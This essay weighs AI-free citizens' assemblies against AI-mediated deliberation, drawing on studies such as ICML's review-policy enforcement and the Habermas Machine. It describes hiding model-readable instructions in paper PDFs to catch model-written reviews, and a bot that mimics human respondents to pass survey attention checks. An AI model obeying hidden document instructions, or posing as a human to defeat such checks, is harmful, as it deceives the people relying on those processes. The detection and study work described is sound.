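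Warnings and obstacles can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of people gave useless answers, and at least 27% may still have used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, points out that a warning can give people the idea of using AI. Some lawyers have a similar worry about warning jurors.

Another problem with surveys is that the respondent may not be a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself. The program takes on an age, an income and a home state, keeps track of its earlier answers and makes typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

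This measures what software can get past, not how many people would break a ban. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflates people who get help from AI with programs that act alone, and never tested whether such a program could keep up an account on a real survey panel. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies were judged likely to be machine-written. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check Prolific's detector. An assembly that meets in person avoids this dispute if it doesn't recruit only through an online form.

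### Reviewers who had agreed to a ban

The clearest case of enforcement comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In 2026, it had two rules for the researchers who reviewed submitted papers. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to work under the ban.

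*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers checked. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of each paper that a person would not see but a language model would read. It told the model to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If both phrases turned up, someone read the review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just remarking on the hidden text.

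They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because a reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. The organisers put the chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000.

The number they missed is much less certain. The 795 reviews they caught were about 1% of all reviews, including those under the permissive rule, so the rate under the ban must have been higher. If half the reviews were under the ban, it was about 2%. Most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, which suggests that around 1,000 reviews came straight from a model that had read the PDF. But the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and it could not catch anyone who asked a chatbot for an opinion and then wrote the review herself. ICLR, another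 machine-learning conference, uses AI-text detectors to flag suspicious papers for people to examine, which covers more cases but accuses more innocent authors.

These reviewers had accepted the ban and understood the technology, and most had papers of their own at stake. Their record is a good reason to doubt any plan that lets members go home each evening on a promise not to use AI. It is a poor guide to how people would behave when deliberating together in person, because the reviewers were working alone on a chore with a deadline.

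### One hundred people for eight days

Suppose a company wants advice on what one of its AI systems should value. An independent body invites 100 randomly chosen adults to a hotel from one Saturday to the next. They hear evidence for three days, discuss and draft for four, and vote on the last day.

Recruitment could begin with letters to random addresses. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent 30,000 and received about 1,750 offers to take part. Fewer people would volunteer for eight days in a row. A program like Westwood's could fill in an online application, so a reply card, a phone call and an identity check at the door would be safer. Ordinary statistical software with published code can pick a representative 100 from those who reply. Organisers should fix the share of chatbot users in advance. On Pew's figures, an American panel would have about 49 chatbot users, including 24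 who use them daily. The experience of sequestered juries suggests paying lost wages and finding carers, or the panel will lose the people who can least afford to come.

None of this removes the effects of prior exposure to AI, which fade slowly. If organisers want members to disclose their chatbot use, they should ask before announcing any rule against it, while nobody has a reason to hide it.

Organisers can prevent some new exposure, though. Someone who learns by letter that she will advise on the values of an AI system may well ask a chatbot what that means. If organisers kept the exact subject secret until the first morning, as exam boards do with their questions, she couldn't ask about it beforehand. Withholding the members' names from the company would also keep it from lobbying them. But members would be giving up a week without knowing the subject, so they would need the right to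 leave on the first day with full pay.

### A model that needs no signal

At the hotel, members would hand in phones, laptops, smart watches, smart glasses and earphones, as the cardinals did in 2025. Jamming the signal wouldn't work, though it would be less intrusive because people could keep their phones for photographs and alarms. Jamming is also generally illegal for private organisers in Britain and the United States.

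A language model is essentially a large file of numbers called weights, and a device that stores the file can run the model by itself. A small model might have 4 billion weights, which take up 2 gigabytes at half a byte each. A recent phone can easily store that and produce replies on its own processor. Because nothing leaves the phone, a jammer can't stop the model from working, and a scanner that searches for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth can't detect its use. Such a model is weaker than the best ones, but it can still produce a fluent argument about whether an AI should ever lie.

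Switching off AI services, as Chinese companies do during the gaokao, doesn't stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Westwood designed his survey program to run on both these models and commercial services.

Organisers therefore have to keep out the devices themselves. Lockers, a list of banned objects and a detector at the meeting-room door would stop most of them. Searching bedrooms would find a few more, but it would treat volunteers as suspects, and they could leave. It seems better to accept that one or two phones may get through and let members admit to using them without a penalty, so that the group can discuss an argument knowing it came from a chatbot.

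Some devices need an exception. A deaf member may rely on software that turns speech into text, and a blind member on software that reads aloud. Much of this software now uses AI, so a complete ban would shut these people out. A workable rule would allow software that converts words from one form to another and forbid software that composes them.

Members would also want to call home, and someone there could read them a chatbot's answer. Court officers used to monitor sequestered jurors' calls, but few volunteers would accept that. Organizers would have to settle for providing a phone in the lobby and asking members not to discuss the subject.

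### The people and papers in the room

Locking up the members' phones doesn't stop the staff from using AI, and the staff need phones and computers to run a hotel full of people. Facilitators matter most because they decide what to ask next and whom to call on. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts guides for facilitators and prompts them privately when someone has not spoken. An AI-free assembly could follow the conclave's example. It would approve a short list of staff in advance, have each of them promise to follow the rules, and keep their devices in an office that the facilitators don't use during sessions.

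Expert witnesses are harder to control. A professor may have spent weeks testing her argument on a chatbot before she arrives, and a search at the door won't reveal it. Courts deal with a similar problem by letting the other side question a witness in front of the jury. The assembly could invite pairs of witnesses who disagree, have them declare any AI they used to prepare, and forbid private conversations with members. Some of the best-informed witnesses would work for the company that built the system, so members would also need to hear from its critics.

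Members also need to see how the system answers people before they can advise on its values, but every answer is a text by an AI. A court would treat such material as an exhibit. Witnesses on each side could choose printed examples, show them to everyone and argue about them. Organisers should say openly that this is an exception to the rule that no briefing text may draw on AI. Showing printed answers is still much safer than letting members chat with the system, because a printed answer can't adapt to the person reading it.

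Other briefing texts could come from writers who work like exam candidates, in a supervised room with printed sources and computers that have no AI software. Two teams with opposing views could each write a part and reply to the other's. The supervision would guarantee that people wrote the briefing, but some of its ideas could still have come from AI through the sources. Old books on ethics are easy to find, but a briefing on current AI has to rely on recent documents, which many people now write with AI.

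An assembly that bans AI loses machine translation. At a 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, people deliberated in seven languages. Chwalisz and colleagues report that an AI tool gave each member a summary of the day in her own language, after a facilitator had checked it. They think AI can take over translation and transcription with almost no harm to deliberation. Human interpreters usually work in pairs because the work is tiring, and an assembly can't afford a pair for every language at every table. Without AI, organisers would have to accept fewer languages or seat people who share a language together, which makes the small groups less mixed. Human and machine translators both choose how to render words like "fairness" or "respect", but members who speak both languages could check a human interpreter's choices as they go.

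One person at each table can write the main points on a large sheet of paper where everyone can correct them. This is slower than automatic transcription and loses detail. But the members would have to group the ideas themselves, and one facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that this work "is the heart of the process". Organisers might keep a sound recording in case of disputes. They would have to decide who could hear it, since the Federal Reserve's experience suggests that people speak differently when they expect the public to read their words.

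### After the members go home

The company now has perhaps twenty pages of recommendations to turn into an AI system's behaviour. AI can influence this step even if nobody used it all week. Executives might read a chatbot's summary of the recommendations. More importantly, developers often train a system by having a model write or grade example answers according to written principles. If the assembly asked for "respect", the model's interpretation of that word would shape what the system learned.

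Ratification offers a partial remedy. The company could publish its interpretation, and a dozen members drawn by lot could return for a weekend, again without AI, to accept or reject it. This would let them judge the wording but not the trained system.

To test the system, members could write cases during the assembly, such as a patient who asks an AI whether her doctor is hiding something, and vote on how it ought to respond. Organisers would lock these away until training was over, because a developer who saw them could train the system to pass. People would then compare its answers with the members' decisions. Suppose it agreed with them on a share p of n cases. If the cases were a fair sample of the situations that mattered, the margin of error would be about

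1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 80% agreement on 50 cases, the margin of error is 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be much use. If each of the 100 members wrote four cases, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. But voting on 400 cases would take much of the week, and the members would disagree about many of them.

### What it would cost

No one has published a budget for a sealed assembly, but the budgets of ordinary assemblies are a starting point. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000 for 110 members over four planned weekends, or about £590 for each of 880 person-days. France's climate convention of 2019–20 had a budget of about €5.4 million for 150 members over seven three-day sessions, or roughly €1,700 per person-day.

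One hundred people for eight days makes 800 person-days. The British rate gives this estimate, in which the wages and staff numbers are assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assembly | 800 × £590 | £472,000 |
| Rise in prices since 2020 | About a third | £157,000 |
| Lost wages for five working days | 100 × 5 × £150 | £75,000 |
| 12 note-takers and 8 interpreters | 20 × 8 × £350 | £56,000 |
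| 20 extra staff for doors and devices | 20 × 8 × £250 | £40,000 |
| Total | | About £800,000 |

The first line alone would come to nearly €1.4 million at the French rate. Much of the difference probably reflects how lavishly each country ran its assembly, so £800,000 is nearer the bottom of the range than the middle. Either sum is small for a large AI company. Keeping AI out accounts for only £96,000 (the last two lines), or 12% of the total, because most of the money goes on bringing people together.

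### A room, a month or a community

The eight-day assembly is the mildest of three levels of protection. Its AI-free room keeps chatbots out of the discussion and drafting, and makes it hard for a company to target members once they arrive. The assembly can still represent people who use AI constantly, which matters because they will live with the results. It leaves out people who can't be away for eight days whatever the organisers pay, such as some carers, seriously ill people and owners of very small businesses. Those who do attend still bring what they have already learned from chatbots.

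An AI-free month would add 22 days at home before the hotel, during which members would avoid chatbots and writing assistants. They could perhaps be paid a daily allowance of £20, which would cost £44,000 for 100 people. Some of AI's recent influence would fade, and members would have time to notice which of their opinions they could explain unaided. But the organisers would have to trust members to comply, and accidental use would be common, since many search engines and email programs now offer AI answers unprompted.

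The month without AI would also change who took part. Some employers expect their staff to use AI, and some people rely on it for company or to cope with a disability. If half of all daily users declined for such reasons and everyone else accepted, daily users' share of the panel would fall from 24% to about 14%. Organisers could recruit more daily users to fill the gap, but those willing to stop for a month may not be typical of daily users.

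The month's effect is worth testing before organisers ask everyone to abstain. They could recruit all 100 people on the understanding that they might have to abstain, choose 50 by lot to do so, and compare the two halves' opinions on the first morning. With groups this small, they could detect only effects of around 20 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. Combining results from several assemblies could detect smaller effects.

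The strictest option is to consult communities whose members rarely use AI, such as Old Order Amish settlements, some monasteries and villages with little internet access. Their members have had few conversations with chatbots, so this comes closer to removing direct prior exposure than any period of abstinence. AI still influences them indirectly through neighbours, officials and the press. The Amish also have long experience of deciding together which technologies to accept.

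Consulting only such communities would leave almost everyone else unrepresented, including the people who depend on AI most. These communities' values also differ from other people's for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as religion, age and income. If a monastery wanted an AI system to encourage silence, that would not show that other people wanted the same thing before they used chatbots. The communities' advice would be most useful for finding concerns that a panel of ordinary users had overlooked. Some may decline to give it because they do not want to improve a technology they have chosen to live without.

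## Is excluding AI better than deliberating with it?

An AI-free assembly gives up real advantages. It spends hundreds of thousands of pounds to hear from about 100 people, while the AI system they discuss may have millions of users. AI can interpret, take notes and combine views for thousands of people at once, and answer participants' questions immediately.

AI can also help people talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents state their views. Their policy positions did not change, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversation without steering their views. Software can draw out people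 who would otherwise say little, according to *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates*, which discusses Afghanistan.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

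1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The software treats the predictions as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
5. The machine writes new statements that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank those too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

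A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In the main comparison with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

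This is a modest win over amateur mediators, who were ordinary participants with some training and could not revise their statements after criticism. Groups also became less divided after using the machine, but not after simply sharing their opinions. That comparison leaves out discussion with a good human moderator, which a citizens' assembly would offer.

The machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far less capable than current ones. Even so, when its developers looked back in 2025, they thought its main advantage was speed and scale rather than superhuman mediation. To include 1,000 people, they suggested finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among groups of tables, so that participants could check the statement at each stage. They acknowledged that statements for very large groups might be bland, and that it would be hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions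 contained invented ones. Participants might also misstate their views to sway the result.

### Do chatbots change minds as deliberation does?

The Habermas Machine works with opinions that people bring to it, but a chatbot can also argue with people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots move opinion in the same direction as human deliberation. It used 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls of the kind Fishkin developed. The study recruited 4,088 Americans online, had each person rate the proposals on one topic, and randomly assigned them to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

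For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion with the change in the original poll. The two were positively related for proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that, if there were no real relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about one time in fifty. The researchers found no such relationship among people who had discussed travel, so the content of the conversation seems to have mattered. They also found no reliable differences between the six models' effects on opinion.

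The conversations did not bring people closer together as the polls had:

| Change in opinions | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03, no clear change |

The increase in spread was not clearly larger than among those who discussed travel (p = 0.07), so the topic may not have caused the increase. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that models tell users what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but did not test this.

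The study is good evidence that chatbots don't push people in arbitrary directions, but weaker evidence that their influence is benign. The p-values show that a relationship probably exists, but not how close it is, and models may move people in the same direction as a poll for worse reasons. The polls are also an imperfect standard. If the briefing writers relied on the same sources as the models, the polls and the models could share the same mistakes. Because each person talked to a model alone, the study can't show what happens when a group deliberates with AI.

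### Agreement is not the same as deliberation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the Habermas Machine doesn't produce deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), he imagines citizens sitting in separate pods and making policy by exchanging text with a machine. They might agree on a sentence without learning why their neighbours disagreed. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. Sætra also worries that people who think a machine is neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

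Palomo Hernández adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation* that the Habermas Machine's design rests on a misreading of Habermas. Habermas thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, but he called consensus "unattainable". The machine needs an agreed statement to succeed, so a group can't finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable.

The best reply is that designers can ask AI for something other than agreement. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes software that first maps the range of views without writing a joint statement. When it does draft statements, each must name the conflicts that remain, and the software picks the one with the highest score:

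α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, and diversity measures how well it reflects minority clusters. Erasure counts the important criticisms it leaves out. Participants' representatives would help set limits on the four weights before the discussion. Anyone could trace a clause to the contributions behind it and challenge the clause, and people would have to ratify the result.

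Nobody has tested this design with real participants, but it shows that the objection applies to a particular goal for the software rather than to AI in general. A group could also use an AI-written draft to start an in-person conversation, which would answer much of Sætra's complaint.

### Whose norms does the mediator carry?

Palomo Hernández examines several of the researchers' choices in the Habermas Machine experiments. The researchers wrote sample questions, used a language model to generate thousands more from them, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One sample asked whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which could suggest that taxes had already gone up a lot. Others asked about horoscopes, but he points out that the researchers could have included questions about regulating big technology companies. He accepts that organisers could use the machine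 with their own questions.

Similar assumptions appear in other projects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that AI engineers tend to favour the "efficient aggregation of preformed beliefs". In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help steer AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and found that the teams shared largely unstated assumptions.

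Defenders of AI mediation can fairly answer that human mediators also have norms, which are harder to inspect. The Habermas Machine combines its predicted votes by an explicit rule, which organisers could change to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues also concluded that bias in the machine's statements did not explain how opinions shifted.

Scale weakens this answer, however. A biased human facilitator affects one table, while a biased model could push every table the same way, and adding tables would not cancel the error. The check on the machine's statements also couldn't detect a bias in the choice of questions people discussed. When the subject is what an AI system should value, the company that supplies the mediator may have a direct interest in the result. An outside body could audit the model, but Weinberg (2026), though hopeful about the technology, warns in *Realizing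 the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern it.

### Sending an agent instead

Some researchers want AI to deliberate on people's behalf. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) argue that even AI-mediated deliberation takes too much of each participant's time, so they built a platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase. Most tenants can't attend every meeting, and one representative can't know what all of them think.

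An agent must first find out what its user thinks, and if it interviews her, its questions can shape her answers. Suppose it asks a tenant whether she cares more about low rent or prompt repairs. She may pick one and never mention that she wants to know her neighbours better. The agent then argues for a preference it helped to create. Human interviewers do this too, but with AI interviews researchers can randomly vary the wording across thousands of people and measure the effect. They would learn which questions steer people, but not which wording brings out what people really think.

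Delegation has a second drawback that better questions can't remove. The tenant doesn't hear her neighbours' reasons, so they can't change her mind.

### Skills that need practice

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, made a broader version of this argument in July 2026. Chwalisz and colleagues compare the ability to deliberate to a muscle that weakens without exercise. They list seven deliberative abilities, including examining one's own values, giving reasons and putting up with conflict, and regard building them as one of an assembly's main purposes. They judge a tool by how its users manage without it. People who have trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, whereas other tools leave their users less capable.

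They admit that researchers have tested few deliberation tools this way and that the evidence of AI's cognitive harm is incomplete. The Turkish mathematics experiment, in which pupils who practised with a chatbot did worse without it, provides some evidence of such harm, but mathematics practice is only loosely comparable to a discussion about values. Most people will attend at most one assembly, and a single week is unlikely to change their abilities much.

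Their argument also doesn't imply a ban, and they don't want one. They note that a calculator can weaken mental arithmetic while making harder mathematics possible. They also describe a Japanese tool called Cartographer. After an expert has spoken, it asks assembly members what they think and what they don't yet understand. The members compare their answers on a screen before talking. A tool like this could give people more practice at explaining themselves, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers.

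Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft, argues that AI agents can't be full partners in democratic deliberation, however well they reason. Citizens must live under the laws they make, and they can hold each other to account. An AI agent isn't subject to the law in the same way, and its user can end the conversation whenever she dislikes what it tells her. Pressly also fears that people who get used to patient, well-informed software will lose patience with one another. He accepts that AI moderators can make people more tolerant of opposing views, but doubts that they make people more tolerant of those who hold such views.

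He is persuasive about membership, and an AI agent should not have a vote in an assembly. But assemblies already learn from people who aren't members. A foreign scientist can give useful evidence without living under the result, and members can question her and then ignore her. By the same reasoning, assemblies could use AI as a source of evidence. Only Pressly's worry about patience counts against that use, and it is a prediction nobody has tested in an assembly.

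### Leaving AI out is a choice too

People who deliberate without AI are still influenced by propaganda, half-remembered news, their parents' prejudices and the briefing writer's choice of what to include. An AI system could tell a member what the briefing left out. It might also correct a false belief that everyone at her table shares, as GPT-4 Turbo did in private conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. If organisers remove AI and put nothing in its place, they make those errors harder to correct.

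Exclusion also burdens some people more than others. Someone who speaks a minority language may lose her only affordable interpreter. Even if speech-to-text software is exempt, a person with severe dyslexia may rely on AI to turn rough notes into sentences. The ban would keep her from contributing in writing but hardly affect a fluent writer.

These are good reasons to provide human helpers, opposing witnesses and exceptions for disability, but weaker reasons to let AI into every discussion. It is worth keeping out an influence with a stake in the result even when other influences remain, just as it is worth keeping a defendant away from the jury. The company that makes the AI probably has no stake in an assembly's choice of bus route, and the gains in access and scale could easily outweigh the risk. The case for exclusion is much stronger when the assembly is advising on the values of that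 company's AI.

### Four compromises

Organisers could limit AI to logistics. Chwalisz and colleagues consider translation and transcription almost harmless, and would also allow captioning and scheduling. They are more wary of first-draft summaries, and think that leaving AI to make sense of the discussion defeats the discussion's purpose. Organisers would need to watch this boundary, because software that transcribes a meeting will often summarise it too.

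A second possibility is to let members consult AI only after each has written down her own view and reasons without it. She could then see how they changed. The Habermas Machine already does part of this by asking for people's opinions before showing them any statement. The notes should stay private so that members feel free to change their minds, as Madison wanted at Philadelphia. A member's first judgment may still reflect AI's influence, because she may have formed it with a chatbot before the deliberation began.

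Members could also consult several models from different companies. This would help if one company had made its model praise its own products. It would help much less with a slant that all the models share. Suppose each model's slant on a question is typically of size σ, and the slants of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The typical slant of the average of k models is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging six models cuts the slant by 59% if their slants are uncorrelated, but by only 9% if the correlation is 0.8. Nobody knows the correlation for questions about values, but the six models in *DeliberationBench* affected opinions in strikingly similar ways.

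Finally, organisers could run some groups with AI and others without it, and compare the results. This is the only one of the four compromises that would measure how AI affects a group's conclusions.

### A test with parallel groups

Suppose the question is whether an AI system should ever deceive someone for her own good. Organisers recruit 600 people for a weekend and privately ask each of them for their views at the start. They divide the participants into 60 groups of ten and randomly assign each group to have no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator. Everyone gets the same briefing, written without AI, and hands in their phone. At the end, participants privately answer the same questions again.

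The assembly test includes human mediators because any mediator might change a discussion. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) uses the same three conditions in an experiment on disputes between a buyer and a seller. An AI always plays the buyer, which makes the disputes easier to compare but means that two people never argue with each other. In the assembly test, everyone except the AI mediators would be human. The human mediators should also get the same chance as the AI mediators to revise their statements, which human mediators did not have in the Habermas Machine study.

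| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| AI groups differ from both other kinds | Something about the AI changed people's conclusions |
| Both mediated kinds agree, and differ from the unmediated groups | Mediation mattered more than who or what provided it |
| All three kinds agree | AI added little during the weekend |

Organisers would need a large effect to see any of this clearly. People in the same group influence each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. If the correlation between members' final answers is c, the effective number of people in each condition is

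200/(1 + 9c)

With c at 0.05, that is about 138. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. At Climate Assembly UK's daily rate, it would cost about £700,000 in 2020 prices. Asking for views on a scale and adjusting for each person's starting position would allow it to detect smaller effects.

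If groups were randomly assigned to deliberate with or without AI, a difference in their decisions too large to be due to chance would show that AI had changed the outcome. It would not show which groups had judged better, because the AI groups might have learned a relevant fact or absorbed the model's preferences. For clues, organisers could check what people had learned and ask them months later whether they still endorsed their answers. They could also let each group read the others' reasons and vote again. If people in the AI-free groups changed their minds after reading an argument that first came from a model, that would at least show the argument could persuade people who had not talked to the model.

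Agreement between the groups is harder to interpret because the test can't detect earlier influence. Random assignment spreads that influence evenly across the three conditions, which makes the comparison fair but also cancels the influence out.

Earlier influence could even produce the agreement. Let V be the position a person would have held if she had never met AI, and M the position that the models favour. Suppose past conversations have already moved her a share s of the way from V to M, and that AI in the room would move her a share r of the distance that remains. If discussion with the rest of her group has no further effect, the average difference between the AI groups and the AI-free groups is

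r(1 − s)(M − V)

Say that M and V are 50 points apart on a 100-point scale, and r is 20%. If nobody has used AI before, the groups end up 10 points apart. If past conversations have already taken everyone 80% of the way, everyone has moved 40 points before the weekend begins, yet the groups end up only 2 points apart, which the organisers might well miss.

Comparing people who rarely use chatbots with daily users would help. If the AI changed the views of only the first group, past influence might explain the difference, although the groups also differ in other ways. Assigning the AI-free month at random would allow a fairer comparison, but the month would undo only part of the effect of years of use.
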